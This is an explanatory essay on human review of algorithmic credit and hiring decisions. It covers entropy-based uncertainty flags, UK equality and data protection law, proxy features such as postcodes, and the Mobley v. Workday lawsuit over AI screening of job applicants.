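Incentives affect how staff use their discretion. If promotion depends on accurate forecasts, an employee may be more cautious than if it depends on how much she lends. Fear of blame can also make her unwilling to depart from the software's recommendation. This fear probably discourages approvals more than refusals, because a bad loan eventually defaults, while nobody notices when the bank turns away a good customer.

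Many employees also misunderstood the software. Some who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it only followed rules. HIIG warns that this confusion can lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. These systems are simple enough to read, like the models Rudin recommends, but that helps little if the bank does not show its staff how they work.

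Banks' internal audit departments, external auditors, BaFin and the European Central Bank all audit the lending process. They look at staffing, legal compliance and new products. These audits could easily miss an analyst who is stricter with one group of applicants, unless the auditor compares her decisions across many files.

Customers can do little about unjustified refusals themselves. HIIG considers German anti-discrimination law too weak in this area. It wants the law to cover consumer credit and to require lenders to disprove discrimination, so that customers can challenge refusals more easily.

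### Measuring how uncertain a prediction is

A model based on machine learning can estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, which allows a more precise version of the yellow light. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse systems that do this with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the estimated probability of repayment. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of either result and 1 when p is 0.5. The lender picks a threshold and gives special treatment to every application that reaches it. With an invented threshold of 0.9, it would work like this:

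| Probability of repayment | Entropy | Flagged as uncertain? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.61 | No |

The system flags everyone with a probability between about 0.32 and 0.68.

This makes sense if the lender approves everyone above 0.5, as Sargeant and colleagues assume. Real lenders usually need a much higher probability, because one default can wipe out the profit from many good loans. If the cut-off is 0.9, an applicant at 0.65 is a clear refusal and one at 0.89 is a close case, but the entropy at 0.89 is only 0.50, so nobody would review that application. Such a lender should refer applications near its cut-off.

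The system's decisions can also be uncertain more often for one group of applicants than for another. Suppose that 800 applicants belong to a majority and 200 to a minority, and that the system flags 10% of the majority and 25% of the minority (these numbers are also invented). It then flags 80 majority applicants and 50 minority applicants, so the minority makes up 38% of the flagged group but only 20% of all applicants.

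One possible reason is that past discrimination has left some groups with short or patchy credit histories. Another is that the model is miscalibrated for the minority. For example, it might predict a 0.65 probability of repayment for a group of minority applicants of whom 85% would repay. The correct probability, 0.85, has an entropy of 0.61, so an accurate model would not have flagged them. Correcting the model would fix this and is cheaper than having a loan officer study every file.

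A loan officer can help when the model is uncertain because it lacks information that she can obtain. But some uncertainty comes from chance. If repayment depends on whether the applicant loses her job next year, the officer can't predict that any better than the model.

### Hiding the prediction or showing it with a warning

The lender can hide the prediction for a flagged application, so that the loan officer decides alone, or show it to her with a yellow flag that warns her that it is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues call the first option "selective abstention" and the second "selective friction".

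Hiding the prediction stops the officer from copying an unreliable number. But it also puts flagged applicants through a different procedure, in which they wait longer and their result depends more on which officer they get. The officer also loses information, since even an uncertain prediction can help her a little.

Showing the prediction avoids these problems, but the officer may then treat the flag as a mark against the applicant. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about applicants whom the model would have narrowly approved but the officer refuses.

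They cite a paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off. They say lenders made these overrides, but the paper appears to be about bail judges, so it may not apply to lending. A few people in that research did outperform the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

Even an officer who treats both groups alike can widen the gap between their approval rates, because a larger share of minority applicants is flagged. Suppose the model would have approved every flagged applicant, and the officer refuses 10% of them in each group. She then turns down 8 of the 800 majority applicants and 5 of the 200 minority applicants, which lowers the majority's approval rate by 1 percentage point and the minority's by 2.5. For the same reason, a more generous officer could narrow the gap by approving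 flagged applicants whom the model would have refused.

For legal reasons, Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning, but they acknowledge that it may not improve decisions. They want experiments to test whether flags lead staff to override predictions more often for some groups than for others.

### An experiment with admissions officers

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a related field experiment at a selective American university, which tested whether experts' decisions change when a score changes for arbitrary reasons. The experts were admissions officers handling 19,545 real applications in the 2022 cycle. They saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application but no warning about how uncertain it was, so the experiment did not directly test yellow flags.

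The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well, one trained on applications from a single year and the other on applications from two years. For each applicant, they randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. The researchers could therefore compare applicants whose higher score was shown to the officers with applicants whose lower score was shown.

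Showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently when the two scores were further apart, and it was close to zero in every demographic group examined.

The result rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only 5.44% of all applicants, and about 4% of those with two different scores. An effect of one percentage point would increase admissions in the latter group by about a quarter, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect that some applicants would care about.

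Even so, the admissions officers relied on the score far less than Wilson's participants relied on the AI's recommendations. The officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university had told them to use the score only as a rough guide to where to focus. Lee and colleagues did not vary these conditions, so they cannot tell which mattered. They also cannot tell whether the officers ignored the scores or only discounted small differences.

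If loan officers with detailed files behave in the same way, hiding a prediction or adding a flag may change few of their decisions. It could matter much more for officers who have little information besides the score.

### Uncertainty flags under the UK Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 covers lending as a service to the public. Direct discrimination under the Act can include treating people worse because of something that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy does to sex. Sargeant and colleagues think high entropy is too loosely connected to any such characteristic to count, since it also depends on things like data quality.

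They consider indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, more likely. A court would examine it in three steps:

1. The lender must have applied a neutral rule or practice. The entropy threshold is one.
2. The rule must put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. In the invented example, minority applicants are two and a half times as likely to end up in the slower and less predictable procedure.
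3. The lender can defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as avoiding wrongful refusals. It would need evidence that the rule achieves this and that no less harmful measure would do.

Hiding predictions is hard to defend at the third step because the lender has several alternatives. It could recalibrate the model, show the prediction with a warning or use different thresholds for different groups. Using different thresholds is risky, though, since it would mean treating applicants differently because of their ethnicity, for example, and direct discrimination can almost never be justified in law.

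The second step may be harder to prove than Sargeant and colleagues suggest. They regard delay and inconsistency as disadvantages in themselves. But the man with the severance pay would have been glad to see an analyst, so a court might want evidence that referral leaves the group worse off.

A warning is easier to defend because all applicants go through the same procedure and the officer always sees the prediction. It could still be unlawful if the lender's records showed that the warnings led staff to refuse more minority applicants. The lender might then have to train its staff, explain the uncertainty better, or require staff to write down their reasons for overriding the model.

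### What counts as meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's version of the GDPR has become more permissive. Most of the reforms in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Software may now make significant decisions alone, but strict conditions apply if it uses especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let her give her side, contest it and get a person to intervene. These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

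The UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance on this phrase in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
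- consider the data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

If a British bank used the German traffic-light system, an analyst's decision on a yellow application would probably count as meaningful human involvement. If a front-desk employee refused a red application and had no authority to decide otherwise, that would not count, and the customer could demand human intervention.

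A customer the analyst refused would have no such right, and she might not get an explanation of the score either. Since the reform, the British right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. An applicant could lose this right because an analyst looked at her file, even if the score strongly influenced the analyst.

Lenders therefore have a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve the process. Sargeant and colleagues point out that data protection law rewards a lender for involving a person, while the Equality Act can make the lender liable if that person's decisions put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. They recommend that lenders record the entropy, whether a flag appeared, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with the model. These records would show whether reviewers ever overrule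 the model, and for which applicants.

The details could still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft in May, and the Information Commission took over its work on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The regulator also has to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) includes an article on what to expect from the code, so the code had presumably not come out by then.

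Clearer rules would be useful, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Confident predictions that rest on a proxy

An uncertainty threshold doesn't catch confident predictions made for a bad reason. Suppose a lender sends an application to a person if the prediction's entropy is at least 0.9 bits, and otherwise approves it only if the predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5. An applicant gets a probability of 0.15 because she lives in a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The entropy is 0.61 bits, so the lender refuses her without a review.

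With an average postcode, her probability would have been 0.60, above the cut-off. The entropy would have been 0.97, so a loan officer would also have looked at her file. Her postcode lowered her score and also kept her application from reaching a person. Nobody would notice this if the lender chose cases for review by uncertainty alone.

A feature attribution would show that her postcode greatly lowered her result, and a counterfactual explanation could show that it changed the decision. But if loan officers had to read an explanation for every refusal, they might as well review every application, so the lender would need software to search the explanations, much as Barach's method rescores applicants and flags the decisions that change. Someone would also have to tell the software that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity.

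Whether it helps to pass an application to a person depends on the problem that the explanation revealed. The lender may be unable to give an acceptable reason for the decision, a proxy may have determined the outcome, or the model may lack relevant facts.

### When the lender cannot give an acceptable reason

Suppose a faithful explanation shows that an applicant was refused mainly because she applied at three in the morning. People who apply at night may default more often, but few lenders would want to give that reason in a refusal letter. Under Regulation B, an American lender would still have to tell her the reason if she asked.

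A loan officer can improve on this decision if she starts again and judges the application on its merits. The reasons she gives will then be the real reasons for the decision. But if she sees the score, agrees with it and writes down a more respectable reason, the applicant will get a worse explanation than before.

The officer also cannot solve the wider problem. If the model penalises people who apply at night, it favours people who apply during the day, and some of them may have got loans for that reason. They won't complain, so nobody will review their applications. The lender should remove the time of day from the model and check whether its predictions get noticeably worse.

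If the lender cannot find specific reasons for the model's refusals, it should stop using the model, and loan officers could decide in the meantime. It also makes sense for a loan officer to review an unusual application when the model is generally easy to explain but two explanation methods disagree about that application.

### When a proxy was decisive

A loan officer who has the same file as the model can only ignore the applicant's unfavourable postcode and guess how far to raise the estimate of 0.15. Rescoring the application gives 0.60 immediately and treats everyone with the same data alike. The officer may also be prejudiced, as the experiments with hiring and lending staff showed.

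The postcode also affects other applicants. Some people from the same area may have got loans on worse terms, and some people from other areas may have got loans because of where they live. The lender should test a model without postcodes. If it predicts almost as well, the lender should replace the old model with it and reconsider the earlier refusals.

People must still decide whether the model may use postcodes at all. This decision affects the whole system, so it belongs to someone who can compare many results and change the model. If individual loan officers make it, the same postcode will count against one applicant but not her neighbour.

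Sometimes a lender cannot easily repair the model. A vendor may control it, or the proxy may contain real information about repayment, as Fahimi and colleagues assume of the missing real-estate loan. A loan officer can then help by getting better evidence about the individual. For example, an applicant's record of paying rent on time for ten years is better evidence about her than her postcode. The officer would make a better decision because of this record, which the model lacked. Knowing about the proxy would only prompt the officer to ask for it.

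### When relevant facts lie outside the model

The strongest reason to give a decision to a person is that the model lacks relevant facts. If an attribution shows that the man with the severance pay was refused a loan because he had no income, an adviser who knows about his savings and pension can see what is wrong with the result. Rudin's judges could likewise see what is wrong with a COMPAS score if they could see that it ignored the seriousness of the crime.

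Field studies suggest that people can use such knowledge well, but don't always. Lee and colleagues describe research by Cheng and colleagues on child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which calls to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between Black and white children, and the staff reduced it to 9%. Schechtman and colleagues studied university advisers and found that roughly two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have. But Albright found that when judges in Kentucky departed from an algorithm's recommended bail conditions, they treated Black defendants more harshly than comparable white ones.

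An explanation lists the facts a model used but cannot list everything the model left out. Someone who knows the applicant's situation has to notice what is missing, and often only the applicant can. *Credit where credit is due*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested how well consumers spot mistakes in credit decisions and found that the type of explanation made a significant difference. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* reports that listing the data behind a decision made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but helped them challenge flawed logic.

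To learn about missing facts, a lender should therefore do more than send customers a list and wait for objections. It could also ask every refused customer whether anything about her finances did not fit on the form.

A reasonable rule would let staff depart from the software only because of a fact outside the model that they can document, that affects repayment and that they would consider for any applicant. The severance pay meets this standard. The employee's bad gut feeling does not, and neither does the credit department's memory of one default in an industry, because a single default is too little evidence about other firms in that industry.

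If the same fact keeps coming up, the lender should add it to the model. Many people take parental leave, for example, so the form could ask when they will return to work and what they will earn. Parents would then no longer depend on finding a helpful employee. The change would presumably help women most, since they tend to take more of the leave. Staff could record why they handled applications by hand, which would show the lender which facts its form was missing. With the model covering common situations, staff would have more time for those too rare to be worth a rule, such as a man with ten months between his last salary and his first pension payment.

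## Mobley v. Workday and the question of who rejected the applicants

Dividing decisions between software and staff works only if someone knows which made each decision. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, an American supplier of personnel software, and that every company turned him down. He cannot tell from the rejections whether a person read his applications.

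Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. Some rejections came within hours of his applying, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. His applications also contained possible proxies for his race (he went to Morehouse, a historically Black college) and his age (his graduation year). Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit* adds that he thought personality tests could reveal his disability.

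### Suing the vendor instead of the employers

Workday was never going to employ Mobley, so he first had to show that discrimination law applied to the company. He began by arguing that it was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. The law firm Proskauer notes that he had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mix of the two.

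Mobley then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, a theory the law firm Seyfarth calls novel. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported him. In July 2024 Judge Lin let the case go ahead because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's software do part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

A vendor does not become an agent if its software only carries out the employer's instructions. Judge Lin's example is an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age so that it can refuse to interview the older ones. But she also seemed worried about leaving vendors outside the law. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that she asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically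 Black college. An employer that did not know about the screening could say it had not intended to discriminate, and the vendor could say it was not the employer.

The judge rejected the claim that Workday itself intended to discriminate, so the case is now about disparate impact, which the plaintiffs can prove without showing intent.

In 2026 Workday again failed to get the main claims dismissed. Judge Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, and she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. On 22 June she also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under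 this law Workday is liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not the employer is also liable.

The same ruling allowed a claim about proxies for disability to proceed. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. Judge Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

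These rulings don't establish that the software discriminates. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, compares a motion to dismiss to asking "So what?" The court decides whether the plaintiffs would have a claim if everything they alleged were true.

### Who belongs to the age collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020, if three things are true:

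1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that nobody met this description because its software does not recommend anyone. Judge Lin pointed out that Workday's own website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". In her view, software can participate in a decision without making it alone, and a "low" grade from the software could count as a refusal to recommend an applicant even if a recruiter pressed the button that rejected them.

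That is a lower threshold than the one in the SCHUFA case, where the lender had to draw strongly on the score. It is also preliminary. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls it a "low bar", and Workday can ask the court to break up the group once the parties have exchanged evidence. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the group.

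### The three disputed features

| Feature | What it does | Who developed it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and grades the match from "low" to "strong" | Workday |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits an open position | HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 |
| Fetch | Finds past applicants whom a recruiter could consider for an open job | HiredScore |

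The plaintiffs have to address these features somewhat separately, because the collective goes back to 2020 but Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch only in 2024. Claims about earlier applications presumably depend mainly on Candidate Skills Match.

If Fetch harms people, it also does so in a different way. An applicant whom Candidate Skills Match grades "low" will probably notice that she did not get the job, but someone whom Fetch leaves out may never learn that the job existed. No recruiter has rejected her, so she has no rejection letter to complain about.

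### Workday's filings of 10 November 2026

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring a class action on behalf of people who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday opposes the class action in one and asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective in the other.

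Workday says it only supplies software and "made none of the decisions" in dispute. Employers choose whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. A court would therefore have to examine each job separately to find out whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of people in the age collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

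Finally, Workday notes that the plaintiffs applied to 112 employers that had enabled at least one disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and that they report the same results from both groups, rejection or silence.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because people joined the lawsuit after employers had rejected or ignored them. They would report those results whether or not the features disadvantage older applicants. A useful comparison would also include younger applicants and successful applicants. The same numbers do create a problem for the plaintiffs, because most of the employers they name had not enabled a disputed feature. Applying for a job through Workday's website is therefore poor evidence that its AI assessed the application.

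### The plaintiffs' answer

The plaintiffs say that employers let Workday's software do part of the work of rejecting applicants. Their complaint quotes a web page where Workday promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". They argue that at many companies an applicant must pass the software's screening to advance.

They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff. A company with a young workforce might then get software that prefers young applicants, much as Amazon's models learned from a decade of mostly male applicants. Workday disputes this. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". Even if that is true, a qualification can be a proxy for a protected trait such as age, so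 the software could still have a disparate impact.

Judge Lin has already answered part of Workday's argument that every employer is different. In her 2025 order she wrote that plaintiffs can use statistics to prove the overall effect of a common system even if it has no discriminatory effect at some employers. At that stage she only had to decide whether Mobley had alleged a common system. In March 2027 she will have evidence about three features that came from two companies and were trained on different data.

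Without explanations, the plaintiffs have had to infer from the timing of their rejections that software was involved. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit* says that some came within minutes and others in the middle of the night. It is unlikely that anyone carefully read an application that was rejected within minutes, but the rejection could come from a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence. Workday's software would then resemble the spreadsheet, for which it is not liable. A recruiter may also have scheduled the night-time messages during the day.

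The number of rejections proves little on its own, because most applications fail even if nobody discriminates. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. People who apply for very competitive jobs will have a much lower chance of an offer than average.

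### What records would show who decided

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the software ranks them. A recruiter opens the first 40 applications, invites 10 people to interview and rejects the other 490 with one click.

The recruiter read only 30 of the 490 rejected applications, though Workday could truthfully say that she rejected them all. The ranking mainly determined the outcome for the other 460, because it kept her from seeing them. So no single answer to who rejected the applicants is right for all of them, even though they applied for the same job.

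Five kinds of record would help to answer it:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The settings for the job | Whether a disputed feature was on |
| The applicant's grade or place in the ranking | Whether the software assessed her, and how |
| The time at which someone opened her application | Whether a person looked at it before the rejection |
| The event that triggered the rejection | Whether it came from a recruiter, an employer's rule or Workday's AI |
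| Interview rates by age, with the feature on and off | Whether the feature widened the gap between age groups |

The first four records would identify the key decision maker for an applicant whose application nobody opened. They would not be enough for the 30 people whose applications the recruiter read, since she might have rejected them on their merits or because of a low grade. The employer could test this by having recruiters assess a sample of these applications without the grades.

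The last record matters most for the age claim. Suppose an employer interviewed 20% of applicants under 40 both before and after it turned the feature on, while the share of older applicants it interviewed fell from 18% to 12%. The impact ratio would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. If similar employers that did not use the feature saw no such change, it would be hard to blame the recruiters alone.

If Candidate Skills Match had overlooked a skill because an older applicant used an outdated name for it, an explanation of the grade that listed the skills the tool found would reveal this. But the explanation would not show whether the recruiter considered the grade, so it cannot replace a record of what happened to the application.

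### Why the plaintiffs do not have these records

Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features. It also said that, with a customer's consent, it could look up the grade that Candidate Skills Match had given an applicant. Its contracts normally forbid it to access applicants' confidential data, except under a court order. Judge Lin therefore thought Workday could probably supply the information needed to notify people.

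However, on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday did not legally control the data, because it had no right to demand it from its customers. The plaintiffs had also sent subpoenas to other organisations, some of which told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

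Workday says the employers made the decisions, and some of those who might have the data refer the plaintiffs back to Workday. Some of the delay may be the plaintiffs' fault. In January 2026 Judge Lin said the evidence indicated that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

Even with the applications, they would need to know people's ages. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a proxy for age, the same proxy Mobley feared the software might use against him.

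The magistrate judge also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet, so it can tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs what the tests found.

For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias tests. That may encourage some companies to test more, because they need not fear that a bad result will end up in court. But a test that nobody outside the company can see is not evidence that a product is fair.

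### How "a person decides" can take a tool outside New York's law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares impact ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity. It does not have to cover age or disability, so it might have found nothing relevant to the age-discrimination collective action in Mobley.

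The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to an interview, 35% to a software score and 25% to a work sample. The employer can argue that the law does not cover the software because the interview counts for more. But if recruiters interview only people with high scores, the score alone rules out everyone else. The law arguably covers the software at that stage, since it applies to screening as well as to the final choice. However, the employer itself assesses whether the law covers the software, and need not publish that assessment.

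If an employer has published no audit, an applicant cannot tell whether the employer uses no software, has decided that a person is in charge of its hiring decisions, or is breaking the law. Someone would have to inspect how its recruiters work to find out.

The city has done little of this. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 of the first two years of enforcement, up to June 2025, and found it "ineffective". The responsible department had misrouted complaints and reviewed published bias audits only superficially. It has promised to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations, but reviewing published audits more carefully would still miss employers that publish none.

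The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe several hundred thousand dollars, but only if the city discovered the tool and showed that the law covered it.

A published audit can also mislead if it combines data from several employers. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants at one company, and the reverse at another. Across both companies, it advances 80 of 200 applicants in each group, an impact ratio of 1, although the ratio at each company is 0.6. This is one reason to look at employers individually, as Workday wants the court to do, but it doesn't support the claim that the software had no part in the decisions.

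### Connecticut's rule against blaming the software

According to Mills, Connecticut has barred the opposite excuse since 1 October 2026. An employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that it used automated technology. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee that the employer escapes liability.

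The rule should stop employers from passing all the blame to a vendor. It helps applicants less when an employer says its recruiter decided and barely looked at the score. The law, known as SB 5, covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. An applicant may therefore have to prove much the same thing as the plaintiffs in San Francisco. She could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim against the employer, since the employer is liable for its recruiters too.

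From October 2027, Connecticut employers will also have to disclose the tool's name and purpose, the types of data it uses and how it assesses people. Applicants would then know that software was involved, which the plaintiffs against Workday have had to guess, but they might still not know what grade they received or whether anyone opened their application.

### The lawyers' case for individual explanations

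The law firm Lewis Silkin, writing while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argues that explanations of individual results are the most important safeguard in hiring. It calls human oversight a "red herring". If a recruiter does not know why the software gave someone a low score, she can hardly judge whether the score was fair, so she will tend to approve it. If she studies every rejected application properly, the software no longer saves the employer time.

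Lewis Silkin also sees limits to audits, because an algorithm may have changed since it was last audited, and an auditor may find a gap between men and women without finding its cause. Until a company knows which factor caused the gap, it cannot tell whether it can justify that factor. An explanation of an individual decision lists the factors behind it, so the rejected applicant can challenge them and the employer can defend them.

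The firm adds that software has a true explanation that can in principle be discovered, while a recruiter can hide her real reasons behind more acceptable ones. This is a good point about software that decides alone, but in the Workday dispute, both the software's and the recruiter's parts in the decision are unexplained. Even a perfect explanation of the grade would not show what the recruiter did with it.

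Cost is probably the least serious objection. Generating an explanation automatically should be cheap compared with paying staff to answer disputes about it. If applicants disputed 1% of the 356 million applications made in 2024 and each dispute took a quarter of an hour, staff would need 890,000 hours. That is an average of about 77 hours a year for each of the more than 11,500 organisations that use Workday's software. The 1% and the quarter of an hour are guesses, and large employers would have far more disputes than small ones, but the burden does not look impossible.

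Secrecy is a better reason to withhold some explanations than others. The law firm Houston Harbaugh describes how closely Workday guarded its bias-testing data, code and results. An applicant does not need any of these to learn that she received a "low" grade because the software found only two of the job posting's eight skills in her application. Applicants might respond by claiming skills they do not have, but they can already copy those from the posting.

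Faithfulness is the hardest. An applicant can compare a list of skills with her own résumé, but she cannot check the reasons given for a complicated model's score, and a language model's stated reasons may leave out the real cause. Lewis Silkin's argument therefore depends on explanations that come from the scoring calculation itself and that someone with access to the system has tested.

A rejection notice could start by stating whether software assessed the application, what result it gave, and whether a person opened the application before rejecting it. In another lawsuit, filed in California in January 2026 against the vendor Eightfold AI, the plaintiffs allege that the company's tools profile and score applicants without adequate disclosure. They rely on consumer-reporting law, so if they win, applicants may be able to learn that a score exists without first having to prove it in a discrimination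 case.
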